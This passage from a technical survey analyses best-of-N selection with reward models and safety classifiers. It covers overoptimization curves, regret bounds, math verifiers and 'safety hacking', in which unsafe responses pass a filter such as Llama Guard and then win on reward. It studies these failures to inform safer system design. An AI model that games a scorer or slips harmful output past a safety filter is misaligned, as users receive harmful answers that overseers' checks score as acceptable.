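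Khalaf and colleagues also produced the peak in a simulation. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt with a small language model, set the score equal to the true value for most of them, and made the true value fall as the score rose among the top scorers. The true value of the winner rose and then fell. Because the errors built in at the top guaranteed this result, evidence that trained scorers behave this way has to come from scorers whose errors nobody designed.

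### Why a low average error does not protect the tail

Developers usually report a classifier's average error on a test set. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ask what such an average can guarantee once the scores are used to select answers. They measure error by ε², the mean of (score − true value)² over candidates from the base distribution. They measure failure by regret, which is how far the expected true value of the system's answer falls below that of an answer drawn from a target distribution of good answers.

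Regret also depends on coverage, which is how readily the generator produces the kind of answer the target contains. Huang and colleagues divide each answer's probability under the target by its probability under the generator, then average this ratio over the target. The average, C, is large when coverage is poor. If the target is a random pick from the best 1% of the generator's candidates, C is 100.

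For values on a scale from 0 to 1, and once N is large enough relative to C, they prove that the regret of best-of-N is at most a constant times

C·ln(1/ε)/N + ε√N.

The term with N in the denominator reflects the chance that no good candidate turns up, which falls as N grows. The term ε√N comes from the scorer's errors. The winner's rank u has density N·u^(N−1), whose mean square is N²/(2N − 1), which is at most N. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error among winners is then at most ε√N.

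Errors that come close to this limit are easy to construct. Suppose ε is 0.01, which would look excellent on a test set. A classifier could have this ε with an error of 0.1 on 1% of candidates and none on the rest. If those candidates are 0.1 worse than the best ones but just outscore them, best-of-N selects one of them 63% of the time at N = 100. Another classifier could have the same ε with an error of 1 on one candidate in 10,000. If these are the worst possible candidates with the highest possible score, best-of-N selects one about 1% of the time at N = 100 and 63% of the time at N = 10,000. A test set of 1,000 candidates would usually contain no example of this more dangerous error.

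Huang and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. For any small ε and any N beyond a constant, some combination of generator, scorer and true reward has a regret of about ε√N, up to logarithmic factors, even though coverage is good. The regret in their construction comes from rare responses that appear only when N is relatively large. They also show that even at the best N, worst-case regret shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), while the lower limit for any method with the same information shrinks in proportion to ε. A thousandfold improvement in the scorer's error therefore cuts the worst-case regret of best-of-N by only a factor of 100. Best-of-N does match the better rate if the largest ratio between target and generator probabilities is bounded, not just the average ratio, but the largest can be exponentially bigger than the average.

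According to the paper's abstract, best-of-N "provably suffers from reward hacking when N is large". This is true in the worst case, but with normal errors, where the average squared error is also fixed, the true value rises at every N. The average squared error is not enough to tell the two cases apart, so a low one is no evidence that a large N is safe, and ε√N doesn't predict what will happen.

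Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, obtain a bound that doesn't grow with N by using a stricter measure of error. They first convert both the score and the true reward to ranks within the base distribution, so that only mistakes in ordering count. They then define a "tilted" error with a parameter β. At β = 0 it is the average squared error, and as β increases it gives more weight to the largest errors, until in the limit it is the square of the single worst one. Their regret bound for best-of-N is

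e·(√C₁ + √C₂) + 2·√(½·ln(1 + (C₁ − 1)/N)),

where e is the worst error, C₁ is one divided by the probability that the generator produces a top-scoring candidate, and C₂ is the same for a candidate that is truly best. As N grows, only the part with the worst error remains.

This kind of guarantee is hard to use. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the generator produces a best answer 5% of the time, so C₁ and C₂ are both 20, and the scorer sometimes gets an answer completely wrong, so e is 1. At N = 256 the bound on regret is about 9.3, but regret can't exceed 1. For long texts, the best single answer may have a tiny probability, which makes C₁ and C₂ enormous. Bounding a norm classifier's worst error would require knowing the most overrated text it will ever score.

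Aminian and colleagues' experiment is more informative about harm scores. They sampled responses to the AttaQ collection of adversarial prompts from a small open model, OLMo-2 1B, ranked up to 256 of them per prompt with a strong or a weak reward model, and had GPT-4o rate how harmless the top-ranked response was. With the weak model, harmlessness declined at large N, but the plotted scores range only from about 0.48 to 0.52, compared with about 0.50 to 0.85 for the strong model. The researchers also used GPT-4o's ratings in place of human judgment, and their instructions to it were muddled, because they defined a scale from 0 to 2 and then asked for an answer of "1, 2, or 3".

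### How this fits with the yes-or-no case

For a yes-or-no norm, a concave ROC curve rules out overoptimization. For graded scores, the same argument rules it out if r(u) never decreases, meaning that candidates with higher scores are never worse on average. Normal errors satisfy this condition because the expected value is half the score. With heavy-tailed errors, the expected value rises with the score at first but then falls back to average, which violates the condition.

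The two theories also agree when the standard is yes-or-no and the errors are of the same kind. Suppose acceptable candidates score 1 + X and unacceptable ones score X, with the same distribution of X. The ROC curve is concave whenever that distribution is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density never curves upward. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions are log-concave, but distributions with power-law tails are not. Far enough up a power-law tail, a shift of 1 hardly changes the density, so the odds that a top scorer is acceptable return to the base odds. For independent errors, log-concavity also ensures that r never decreases in the graded case.

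Light tails do not prevent reward hacking if the errors depend on value. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyzes best-of-N on problems with right and wrong answers by comparing the upper tails of the scores for each. It finds that normally distributed scores can produce reward hacking if the scores of wrong answers vary more. Suppose acceptable candidates score 2 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and unacceptable ones score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2. An acceptable candidate outscores an unacceptable one 81% of the time. But above a score of about 2.7, the odds that a candidate is acceptable fall as its score rises, and above about 4.6 they are lower than for a candidate picked at random. About 1% of unacceptable candidates score that high, so a set of a few hundred will usually contain some.

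A concave ROC curve for a yes-or-no label can also hide a decline in graded scores. The earlier classifier scatters a few bad candidates evenly among the acceptable ones, so that 2 in every 62 candidates in its upper group are bad. More selection raises the share of acceptable winners from 60% to about 97%. Suppose the bad candidates in the top tenth of that group are death threats and all other bad candidates are tactless remarks. Death threats then make up 0.2% of the generator's output but 3.2% of the winners at large N, sixteen times as many. If a tactless remark counts as 1 unit of harm and a death threat as 100, the average harm per output rises from 0.6 to 3.2, even though the failure rate falls by more than nine tenths. Raters who mark each text only as acceptable or unacceptable would record only the lower failure rate.

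## Experiments with a known standard: reward-model overoptimization and how far it carries over

Whether a larger N helps depends on where a scorer's errors fall among its highest scores. To measure this for a real scorer, researchers need to judge thousands of candidates for the same prompt against the true standard, far more than they can pay people to judge. Some have therefore replaced people with a large reward model, and others have used math problems with known answers.

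### A reward model in place of people

The best-known experiment is reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, built for OpenAI's instruction-following model InstructGPT, as the "gold" standard, so its scores were correct by definition. A 1.2-billion-parameter generator answered a broad range of instructions. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. The researchers trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of these pairs. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

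They then selected answers by each proxy's score and tracked the gold score of the selected answers as N grew. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

For such experiments, the researchers draw one pool of M candidates per prompt, rank it by proxy score, and reuse it for every N. The candidate at rank i from the bottom has the highest proxy score in C(i − 1, N − 1) of the C(M, N) possible sets of size N, so weighting each gold score by that share gives the selected candidate's average gold score over all sets. OpenAI used the same estimator for WebGPT. It greatly reduces sampling, but as N approaches M, the estimate for each prompt depends on only a handful of top candidates, and at N = M it depends on just one.

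The rise and fall appears in averages over many prompts. Single prompts can look quite different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters made these choices:

| N | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | a ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
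| 3,000 to 10,000 | a bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

### The fitted curve and its peak

Let d be the square root of the divergence from the base distribution, and set the average gold score of unselected answers to 0. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score of the best-of-N winner follows

R(d) = d(α − βd).

The coefficient α gives the initial rate of improvement, and β gives the strength of the downward bend. The slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

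The gain falls to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance of the peak and therefore four times its divergence. Because divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of N, the gain declines very slowly as N increases. If the peak is at N = 32, or 2.5 nats, the winner remains better than an unselected answer until 10 nats, or N of about 60,000. Halving β with α fixed would double the best achievable gain and move the peak from N = 32 to about 60,000.

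The researchers chose this formula by trial and error, using data up to N = 1,000. It then predicted the results well when they ran best-of-N up to N = 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose it. But the formula must eventually fail for any standard with a lowest possible score, because it predicts ever larger losses as d grows.

If the proxy's errors were normal and independent of true value, the gold score would keep rising with N, and no β term would be needed. The researchers attribute the β term mainly to extremal Goodhart, meaning that selection favors answers unlike those the proxy learned from. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't distinguish it from others, such as heavy-tailed errors.

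Larger proxies reached higher gold scores and had a smaller β, which fell roughly logarithmically with the number of parameters. More training data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, though less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the data didn't make up for having less of it. One pass over 8,000 comparisons brought the test loss down to 0.655, while four passes over 2,000 left it at 0.684, close to the chance level of 0.693.

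A larger generator, with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, gained less from selection because it started out better. Its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller generator's. This suggests that a stronger generator doesn't by itself cause overoptimization sooner, but a comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence.

Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. In OpenAI's experience, reinforcement learning began to do harm at around 10 nats. Best-of-N reaches that divergence at about N = 60,000, but it may start to do harm at a smaller N. Gao and colleagues conclude that divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization across methods.

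### What a gold model cannot reveal

These curves measure how far a proxy departs from the gold model, not how far either departs from human judgment. The gold model and the proxies all used the GPT-3 architecture, and they may well share mistakes. If both score confident nonsense too highly, the proxy will select it and the gold score will rise, which will count as an improvement. In the riddle above, the gold model scored the pothole higher than the sponge, although the sponge is the usual answer. One riddle proves little, but nobody asked people to judge the selected answers, so we can't tell how often this happened.

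Mistakes shared by the proxy and gold models make overoptimization look milder than it is. But a proxy also loses gold score whenever it fails to copy a quirk of the gold model that people wouldn't care about, which makes overoptimization look worse than it is. Gao and colleagues warn that correlation between reward models might keep their results from carrying over to real settings. They say the main limitation is that their design leaves out the gap between the labels people give and what people actually want. A labeller may choose an answer that only appears to do what was asked, and selection then favours answers like it.

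### Mathematics answers with a key

An answer key removes the need for a gold model. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had already seen accuracy fall as N increased on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters on the 7,500 training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each, and labelled a solution correct if it reached the right final answer. They then trained a second model, the verifier, on these labels to predict the probability that a solution is correct. On new problems, the system returned the solution that the verifier rated most likely to be correct.

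The share of problems solved rose as the number of solutions per problem grew to 400, then began to fall. The researchers suspect that larger searches are too likely to find a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. They call such solutions "adversarial", a loose term because the generator wasn't trained to fool the verifier. For most tests they used 100 solutions per problem, which gave most of the benefit with modest computation.

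This verifier is more like a norm classifier than any other scorer in this section, because it learned a yes-or-no label and outputs a probability. If the decline is real, not noise, the theorem on concave ROC curves implies that on at least some problems, a higher score meant worse odds of being correct over some range of scores.

The researchers also let the highest-ranked solutions vote on the final answer. With 100 solutions, voting worked best among the top 3 to 5, and with 3,200, among about the top 30. Correct answers were evidently still common near the top. But wrong solutions tend to give different answers, which helps any vote, so the result doesn't prove that the highest-scoring solution was worse than the ones just below it. Voting also requires candidates that can match exactly, so it suits numerical answers but not most texts.

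The key has its own blind spot, because a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning counts as correct.

A later, informal experiment found a similar pattern with a weak generator, Zephyr 1.6B, on the harder competition problems in MATH. A classifier trained on about 15,000 pairs of right and wrong solutions picked among solutions to other problems. As N grew, the share of correct answers often rose and then fell. In a second test, the experimenter slightly tilted the classifier's score toward solutions that a stronger model rated as worse. Correctness could then fall sharply before the original classifier's score dropped at all. That test was artificial, since few real scorers are built to mislead, but it shows that candidates with nearly equal scores can differ greatly in correctness.

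### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Scorers and generators have improved much since then, so we can't assume the old curves describe current systems. Newer experiments still find declines, but not in every case.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* tested six reward models from the upper ranks of RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for such models. The researchers scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs in mathematics, formal proofs and programming. As N grew, accuracy rose, levelled off or fell, depending on the setting. It fell particularly often with one reward model, RAMO-Llama3.1-8B. Correct answers scored higher on average, but for most of the reward models the scores of wrong answers were often more spread out.

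The paper also estimates where the harm begins. If both groups have normally distributed scores and the wrong answers vary more, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at around

N = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

This is a rough scale, not the exact best N. It is extremely sensitive to the difference between the standard deviations. With means 2 points apart, a difference of 1 gives N ≈ 7, and a difference of 0.5 gives N ≈ 3,000. Two scorers that look alike in an ordinary accuracy test could therefore behave very differently at N = 100.

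Khalaf and colleagues repeated the gold-and-proxy design with 12,600 responses per prompt from a 1.4-billion-parameter generator. The gold model, AlpacaRM, had learned from human preferences. In some runs, the gold score rose and then fell. However, the proxies had only 44 million parameters, and in the runs shown in the paper, noise had been deliberately added to a quarter of their training labels. These runs confirm that errors nobody designed can produce the decline, but they provide little evidence of how common it is with good scorers.

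Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used much stronger models, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion from a different model family. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For every proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score at any N up to 8,192. This peak grew in line with √(ln M), which fit far better than M or √M, although for the smallest proxy the data can't distinguish √(ln M) from ln M. The pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

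Growth of this kind is slow. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(ln M) goes from 2.5 to 3.6. The researchers explain it with a simple model in which gold rewards are normally distributed and a share p of all possible responses is relevant to any given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant. The scorer knows nothing about the others, so the best it can do is find the best of those 2pM. The gain over an unselected response is then at most

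σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of gold rewards and K is the allowed divergence. They recommend a K of about ln(pM). For best-of-N, that works out to an N of roughly 2.7 times pM, so the useful N grows in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

This theory describes an upper limit on gold reward but doesn't explain the decline. Its ideal proxy scores each response by its expected gold reward given the data, and selecting by that score never lowers gold reward on average. A decline therefore requires a proxy that misestimates this expectation. The fitted law also covers only the peak of each curve, so a designer can't use it to estimate how much gold reward a badly chosen N would lose. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

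Two further papers suggest that a scorer's high scores and good test results are both weak evidence about what selection will do. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), the researchers selected among up to 405 responses with three kinds of reward model. The standard kind gave its winners the highest scores of the three, but the gold model gave those winners the lowest. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies generator training instead of best-of-N, and compares scorers that reason before they judge with scorers that answer at once. The reasoning scorers did better on fixed test sets, but that advantage usually reversed once the researchers trained generators against the scorers.

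### From reward models to norm classifiers

The gold reward in these experiments has no ceiling, so a larger N keeps turning up better answers, which offset some of the scorer's mistakes. A yes-or-no norm offers no such reserve. Most candidates from a decent generator are already acceptable, and a few draws are enough to avoid the plainly bad ones. Suppose 90% of candidates are acceptable, 9.9% are plainly bad, and 0.1% are bad but score above everything else. The chance of a bad winner is then

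1 − 0.999^N + 0.099^N,

which is 10% for a single draw, 0.4% at N = 3 and 9.5% at N = 100. In the earlier example with the same share of overrated candidates but 40% bad overall, the best N was 7. So if a classifier makes errors at the very top, a binary standard makes overoptimization begin sooner.

Saturated scores make overoptimization less likely if the system breaks near-ties at random, as Delphi's story writer did. If it ranks near-tied candidates by score instead, a slight bias in the classifier is enough to determine which one wins, as in the experiment with the tilted score.

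False acceptances also usually do more harm than false rejections, so developers can penalize them more heavily in training. This makes sense for a system with a threshold, but it doesn't help strict best-of-N. In an ideal classifier, the heavier penalty divides every candidate's estimated odds of being acceptable by the same factor. Fewer candidates pass the threshold, but their order stays the same, so best-of-N selects the same candidate.

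When some bad candidates do more harm than others, selection is more likely to increase total harm, provided that the worst candidates are among those the classifier overrates. In the example above, if an overrated candidate does ten times as much harm as a plainly bad one, the best N drops from 3 to 2, and from N = 11 onward the system would do less harm by using its first candidate. If the worst candidates are instead the easiest to recognize, as crude threats may be, selection removes them early and the risk is smaller than one would expect from the error rate.

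Training data may be the most serious difference. In the experiments of Gao, Cobbe and Aouad and their colleagues, the scorer learned from answers by the same generator that later supplied the candidates, or by a very similar one. Even under these favourable conditions, declines appeared in Gao's and Cobbe's experiments. *From Curiosity to Caution* gives the usual explanation, that a very large N brings up atypical responses which the scorer's training covered poorly. A norm classifier such as Delphi learned from short descriptions of everyday situations. When it is used to score an action plan or a page of machine-written text, even the first candidate may be atypical, before any selection. This makes overoptimization more likely.

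Delphi's training set is large, with 1.7 million judgments against the 90,000 comparisons behind Gao's main curves, and more data did help in the gold-model experiments. But in the model of Aouad and colleagues, only relevant data count. If one judgment in a thousand bears on the situation at hand, 1.7 million are worth 1,700. (That fraction is only an illustration, and nobody has measured it for Delphi.)

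Many systems use a small N, which makes overoptimization less likely. Delphi's story writer chose among five sentences, while selection with the mathematics verifier became harmful only beyond 400 solutions. Choosing among a few candidates can bring large benefits with little computation: OpenAI reports that even best-of-4 gave WebGPT a significant boost in human preference. For most published uses of a norm score, I expect too little selection to be at least as common a problem as too much. But a small N doesn't guarantee safety, since the best N in the examples above is 2 or 3. In robotics, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds that choosing actions by predicted safety and task scores increasingly favours overrated candidates as N grows, and it already tests remedies at N = 75.

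Even with a small N, selection pressure accumulates when a system selects repeatedly. The story writer chose among five candidates four times per story. Each choice adds at most 0.81 nats of divergence, so the four together add at most 3.2 nats, the same as a single choice among about 68 complete stories. The harm may differ, since equal divergence can have different effects under different methods. But if the system selects a candidate that the classifier overrated in 0.5% of choices at N = 5, and the choices are independent, an agent that makes 100 choices will take at least one overrated action in 39% of its runs.

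## Experiments that filter for safety and then rank for reward

Under filter-then-rank, drawing more candidates doesn't change the share of bad ones among those that pass the filter. The selected candidate can still get worse, because the bad ones may rank higher on reward.

Wachi and colleagues call it safety hacking when the system returns a candidate that passes the learned safety filter but violates the true standard. Abstaining doesn't count. They separate two causes. Contamination is the presence of unsafe candidates among those the filter admits. Amplification is the further increase in the rate of unsafe answers when the ranking favours those candidates. If 2% of the admitted candidates are unsafe, picking one at random gives an unsafe answer 2% of the time. If ranking by reward raises this to 20%, the filter is no worse than before, and the additional 18 percentage points come from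 amplification.

### When an unsafe candidate outranks the safe ones

For a fixed prompt, let A(t) be the probability that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and has a reward score above t. Let B(t) be the same probability for an unsafe draw. Wachi and colleagues prove that the chance of safety hacking with N independent draws is at least

(1 − A(t))^N − (1 − A(t) − B(t))^N

and at most

1 − (1 − B(s))^N + (1 − A(s) − B(s))^N,

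for any levels t and s. The lower bound is the probability that no safe survivor scores above t while at least one unsafe survivor does, in which case an unsafe one must win. The upper bound comes from the opposite event. If some safe survivor scores above s and no unsafe one does, a safe one must win, so hacking can happen only when this event fails.

Suppose 1% of all draws are unsafe, pass the filter and outrank every safe candidate. If t is the highest reward that any safe candidate that passes the filter can get, then A(t) = 0 and B(t) = 0.01, so the lower bound is 1 − 0.99^N. The system then returns an unsafe answer at least 63% of the time at N = 100 and at least 99% of the time at N = 500.

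Selection can still favor unsafe candidates when some safe ones also have high rewards. Suppose 0.1% of draws are safe, pass the filter and have rewards above some level, while 1% are unsafe, pass the filter and have rewards above that level. At N = 200, the probability of selecting an unsafe candidate is still at least 71%. Even if far more safe candidates than unsafe ones pass the filter, a large N makes the result depend on the few with the highest rewards.

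The corresponding theorem for unlimited N requires a level t_N that can change with N, such that

N·A(t_N) → 0 and N·B(t_N) → ∞.

The condition is that, as N grows, the expected number of safe survivors above the level shrinks to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones grows without limit. Safety hacking then becomes certain as N grows. Normally distributed reward errors are enough to cause this if they vary more among unsafe survivors than among safe ones and the true rewards are bounded. If the condition holds for a share ρ of prompts, the average rate of safety hacking over all prompts eventually reaches at least ρ.

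Low average errors don't rule this out. Wachi and colleagues construct a case with only two possible outputs, where the unsafe one has probability ε, just passes the filter and gets a slightly higher reward score than the safe one. The root-mean-square errors of the filter and the reward model are both proportional to √ε, so they can be arbitrarily small, yet best-of-N picks the unsafe output with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N. For ε = 0.0001 and a filter threshold of 0.95, the filter's error is below 0.01. The probability of picking the unsafe output is then only 2.5% at N = 256, and it takes about 30,000 draws to reach 95%. The factor-N bound still holds, so when N is small, best-of-N seldom selects rare false acceptances, even if the reward model ranks them first.

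### A simulation with known answers

Wachi and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial candidates, of which 39% were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe but passed, and 60% were correctly rejected. Among those that passed, the safe candidates had a true reward of 0.8 and the unsafe ones 0.2. The reward model's errors were normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe candidates and 1.0 for unsafe ones, so an unsafe candidate usually scored lower than a safe one but occasionally scored far above its true reward.

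When at least one candidate passed the filter, the hacking rate rose from 2.3% at N = 1 to 99.96% at N = 8,192, and the average true reward fell from 0.786 to 0.200, the value of an unsafe candidate. Picking a survivor at random kept the hacking rate near the contamination level of 2.5%, so admitting unsafe candidates wasn't enough to cause the collapse. The simulation's settings imply a hacking rate of about 3% at N = 16, 14% at N = 100 and 69% at N = 1,000.

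Two controls confirm the mechanism. When the researchers gave the unsafe candidates the same error spread as the safe ones, 0.2, hacking fell to zero by N = 32, although the filter admitted as many unsafe candidates as before. When they removed the unsafe survivors, hacking was impossible at any N. They also varied the spread while holding N at 8,192, and a value of 0.6 already gave a hacking rate of 0.697. These results follow from the theory, so the simulation illustrates the theorems but does not show whether real reward models have such errors.

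### Two reward models, opposite results

For a test with language models, the researchers collected 714 test prompts and 179 validation prompts from three sets of harmful requests. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote 256 responses to each prompt. The filter was Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier from Meta, and a response passed if its estimated probability of being safe was at least 0.95. The reward model was Beaver, from Peking University. There were too many responses (228,608) for people to read, so the researchers used the classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, as the standard for safety. Safety hacking here means choosing a response that Llama Guard passes and the HarmBench classifier labels unsafe.

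They then replaced Beaver with a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, and kept the responses, the filter's decisions and the HarmBench labels the same.

| | N = 1 | N = 256, Beaver | N = 256, Skywork |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe response chosen | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| No safe response available | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Unsafe response outranks the safe ones | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |

The last two rows split the first row by cause, with small mismatches due to rounding. An unsafe response is selected either because the filter passed no safe one, or because the best unsafe response that passed has a higher reward score than the best safe one. At N = 1 there is nothing to rank, so the first cause accounts for the whole 9.1%. With more responses, the filter nearly always passes a safe one, and the first cause shrinks to 1.6%. This drop is the same under both reward models because it depends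 only on the filter. The second cause grows from zero, and its growth exceeds the drop under Beaver but not under Skywork.

The reversal shows that the filter's error rate doesn't determine whether a larger N makes this kind of system safer or less safe. Only the ranking differed between the two runs, so it must account for the gap of 6.6 percentage points at N = 256, which is very unlikely to be chance with 714 prompts. A company could therefore make its system less safe by changing the reward model, without changing the safety filter or the results of any test of the filter alone.

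All these rates exclude cases where the system abstained. Abstentions become rarer as N grows, so the rates at N = 1 and N = 256 cover slightly different mixtures of prompts. This alone could raise the hacking rate if the prompts that rarely yield a passing response also have the most false acceptances. Wachi and colleagues controlled for this by picking a passing response at random from the same sets. The hacking rate under selection by Beaver's score rose further above that baseline as N grew.

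They also repeated the Beaver experiment with Google's ShieldGemma 2B as the filter, at a threshold that passed about the same share of validation responses. Hacking rose from 12.1% to 14.8%. With standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points, the increase is weak evidence by itself, but the breakdown of hacking followed the same pattern as before. The share with no safe response available fell to 1.0%, and the share where an unsafe response outranked the safe ones rose to 13.8%. At N = 256, Beaver ranked the best unsafe response above the best safe one on 35% of the prompts that had both kinds.

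### Why Beaver prefers unsafe answers

Wachi and colleagues attribute amplification to errors in the reward model. But their theorems don't require any error, because A(t) and B(t) depend only on the scores. A reward model that measured helpfulness perfectly would still cause safety hacking if the most helpful answers to a harmful request were the harmful ones.

Beaver's training makes this a plausible explanation. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) had crowdworkers rank pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, without letting one criterion affect the other. In one example, where a user asks how to become a serial killer, the fuller and better organized answer ranks higher for helpfulness and the refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. Beaver learned only from the helpfulness rankings. A separate cost model learned from the harmlessness rankings, and the two models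 were meant to be used together during training. In the filtering experiment, Llama Guard replaces the cost model, and nothing in Beaver's training data trains it to lower the score of a response that passes the filter but is still harmful.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained Skywork more broadly, on 26 million pairs of answers from general preference data that did not separate helpfulness from harm. Skywork scores 96.7 on the safety part of RewardBench 2 and picks the better answer in 82.8% of comparisons on the harmlessness part of another benchmark, RMB. It probably acts as a second safety check on whatever Llama Guard lets through, although nobody has tested this explanation, for example by retraining Beaver on combined rankings.

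If the explanation is right, Skywork's result won't apply to systems whose second score is unrelated to norms, such as an agent that ranks permitted moves by the points they earn in a game. Beaver's result is a better guide to those systems, because ranking by such a score doesn't systematically favour acceptable candidates and will favour unacceptable ones whenever breaking the norm raises the score.

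A system can also use the safety score in the ranking, not only as a cut-off. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) subtracts a multiple of each response's estimated harm from its reward and fits the multiplier on a small calibration set to keep the average estimated harm within a limit. A response that would barely have passed a filter then needs a higher reward to offset its harm score. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), which uses a similar penalty, reports over 90% safe responses at N = 10, though its generator had already had safety training. It also acknowledges that errors in the reward and harm models can spoil the result as N grows very large. A penalty helps little with the worst false acceptances, because a dangerous response that the harm model scores as harmless receives no penalty.

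### A sampler that limits amplification

Wachi and colleagues propose a different remedy, which they call constrained pessimistic sampling. It filters the candidates as before, then draws one survivor at random, with higher rewards making a survivor more likely to be drawn. First it clips the rewards to a fixed range, so that one enormous score can't dominate. Each survivor with clipped reward r then gets the weight

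max(0, (r − λ)/β),

where λ is set so that the weights average 1. The probability of drawing a survivor is its weight divided by the number of survivors.

The parameter β controls how closely the sampler follows the reward. If four survivors have rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 2, then with β = 1 the best has a 56% chance of selection, the next 31%, and the other two 6% each. With β = 10, the chances range only from 23% to 28%. With β = 0.2, the sampler always picks the best, as in plain best-of-N.

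The method comes with a guarantee that doesn't depend on N. Write R for the width of the clipping range and κ for the share of unsafe candidates among those that pass the filter. The probability of returning an unsafe candidate, given that something passes, is at most

κ + √((R/β)·κ(1 − κ)).

The proof also shows that no weight can exceed 1 + R/β, which gives a simpler limit of (1 + R/β)·κ. This limit is tighter than the paper's whenever it is below 1. For plain best-of-N, the factor is N instead of 1 + R/β. In the simulation, with R = 4, β = 1 and κ = 2.5%, the paper's formula limits the hacking rate to 34% and the simpler one limits it to 12.5%.

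The measured rates were much lower. With β = 1, hacking stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% at every N up to 8,192, and the true reward remained near 0.79. Hacking was more common with smaller values of β, reaching 4.2% for β = 0.1 and 15.2% for β = 0.02 at N = 8,192.

With the language models, the sampler stayed closer to the random-choice baseline under Beaver than plain selection, which takes the highest-reward response. Under Skywork, the sampler did worse than plain selection, returning an unsafe response 8.7% of the time at N = 256, compared with 6.8%. Skywork tended to rank safe responses above unsafe ones, so always taking its top-ranked response was safer than following its ranking only in part, as the sampler did.

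This limitation is built in, because the underlying theorem restricts how far the hacking rate can move from κ in either direction, and therefore how much a good ranking can improve on the filter. The sampler also can't lower κ, because it can't recognize the false acceptances. The sampler suits a designer who doesn't know which way the reward model leans and wants to limit the worst case. A designer who has measured the lean and found it dangerous would usually do better to change the reward model.

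### How much weight the percentages can bear

The main weakness of the language-model experiment is that it relies on a second classifier to judge safety. The 9.1% contamination rate measures how often the HarmBench classifier flags a response as unsafe after Llama Guard has passed it, and no human checked which of the two was right. If the HarmBench classifier wrongly flags 5% of safe responses, about half of that 9.1% is false alarms. The experiment also counts responses that both classifiers wrongly accept as safe, so the 9.1% doesn't include them.

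*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives reason to worry about both kinds of error. It compares the verdicts of four safety judges, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, with 6,642 human labels for responses that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful. On a set balanced between harmful and harmless responses, the four judges did little better than chance on average. The HarmBench classifier correctly classified about 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to unmodified harmful requests and about 58% of those from a larger model. For several kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong.

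These were unusually hard cases, so the HarmBench classifier must do better on the full set of responses in the filtering experiment, many of which are probably plain refusals. But the hacking rate depends on the responses on which two classifiers disagree, and those are likely to be hard too.

Even a carefully chosen judge makes many such errors. The evaluator for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) passed 16.4% of hazardous responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones, the best balance among the combinations its developers tried. They advise against treating absolute rates of unsafe responses as precise, but consider comparisons between systems under the same evaluator more reliable. By that reasoning, the difference between Beaver and Skywork is more reliable than either the 13.4% or the 6.8%. The comparison could still be biased, because the two reward models pick different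 responses and the classifier may misjudge one set more often than the other. For instance, it may mistake a detailed but harmless answer for compliance more often than a short refusal.

The researchers also had GPT-5 mini rate the selected responses for safety and usefulness together. The ratings fell as N grew under Beaver, while Beaver's own scores rose. This agrees with the HarmBench result, but the researchers told GPT-5 mini to give zero to both unsafe and unresponsive answers. A plain refusal of a harmful request is safe but arguably unresponsive, so it is unclear how much of the fall reflects a decline in safety.

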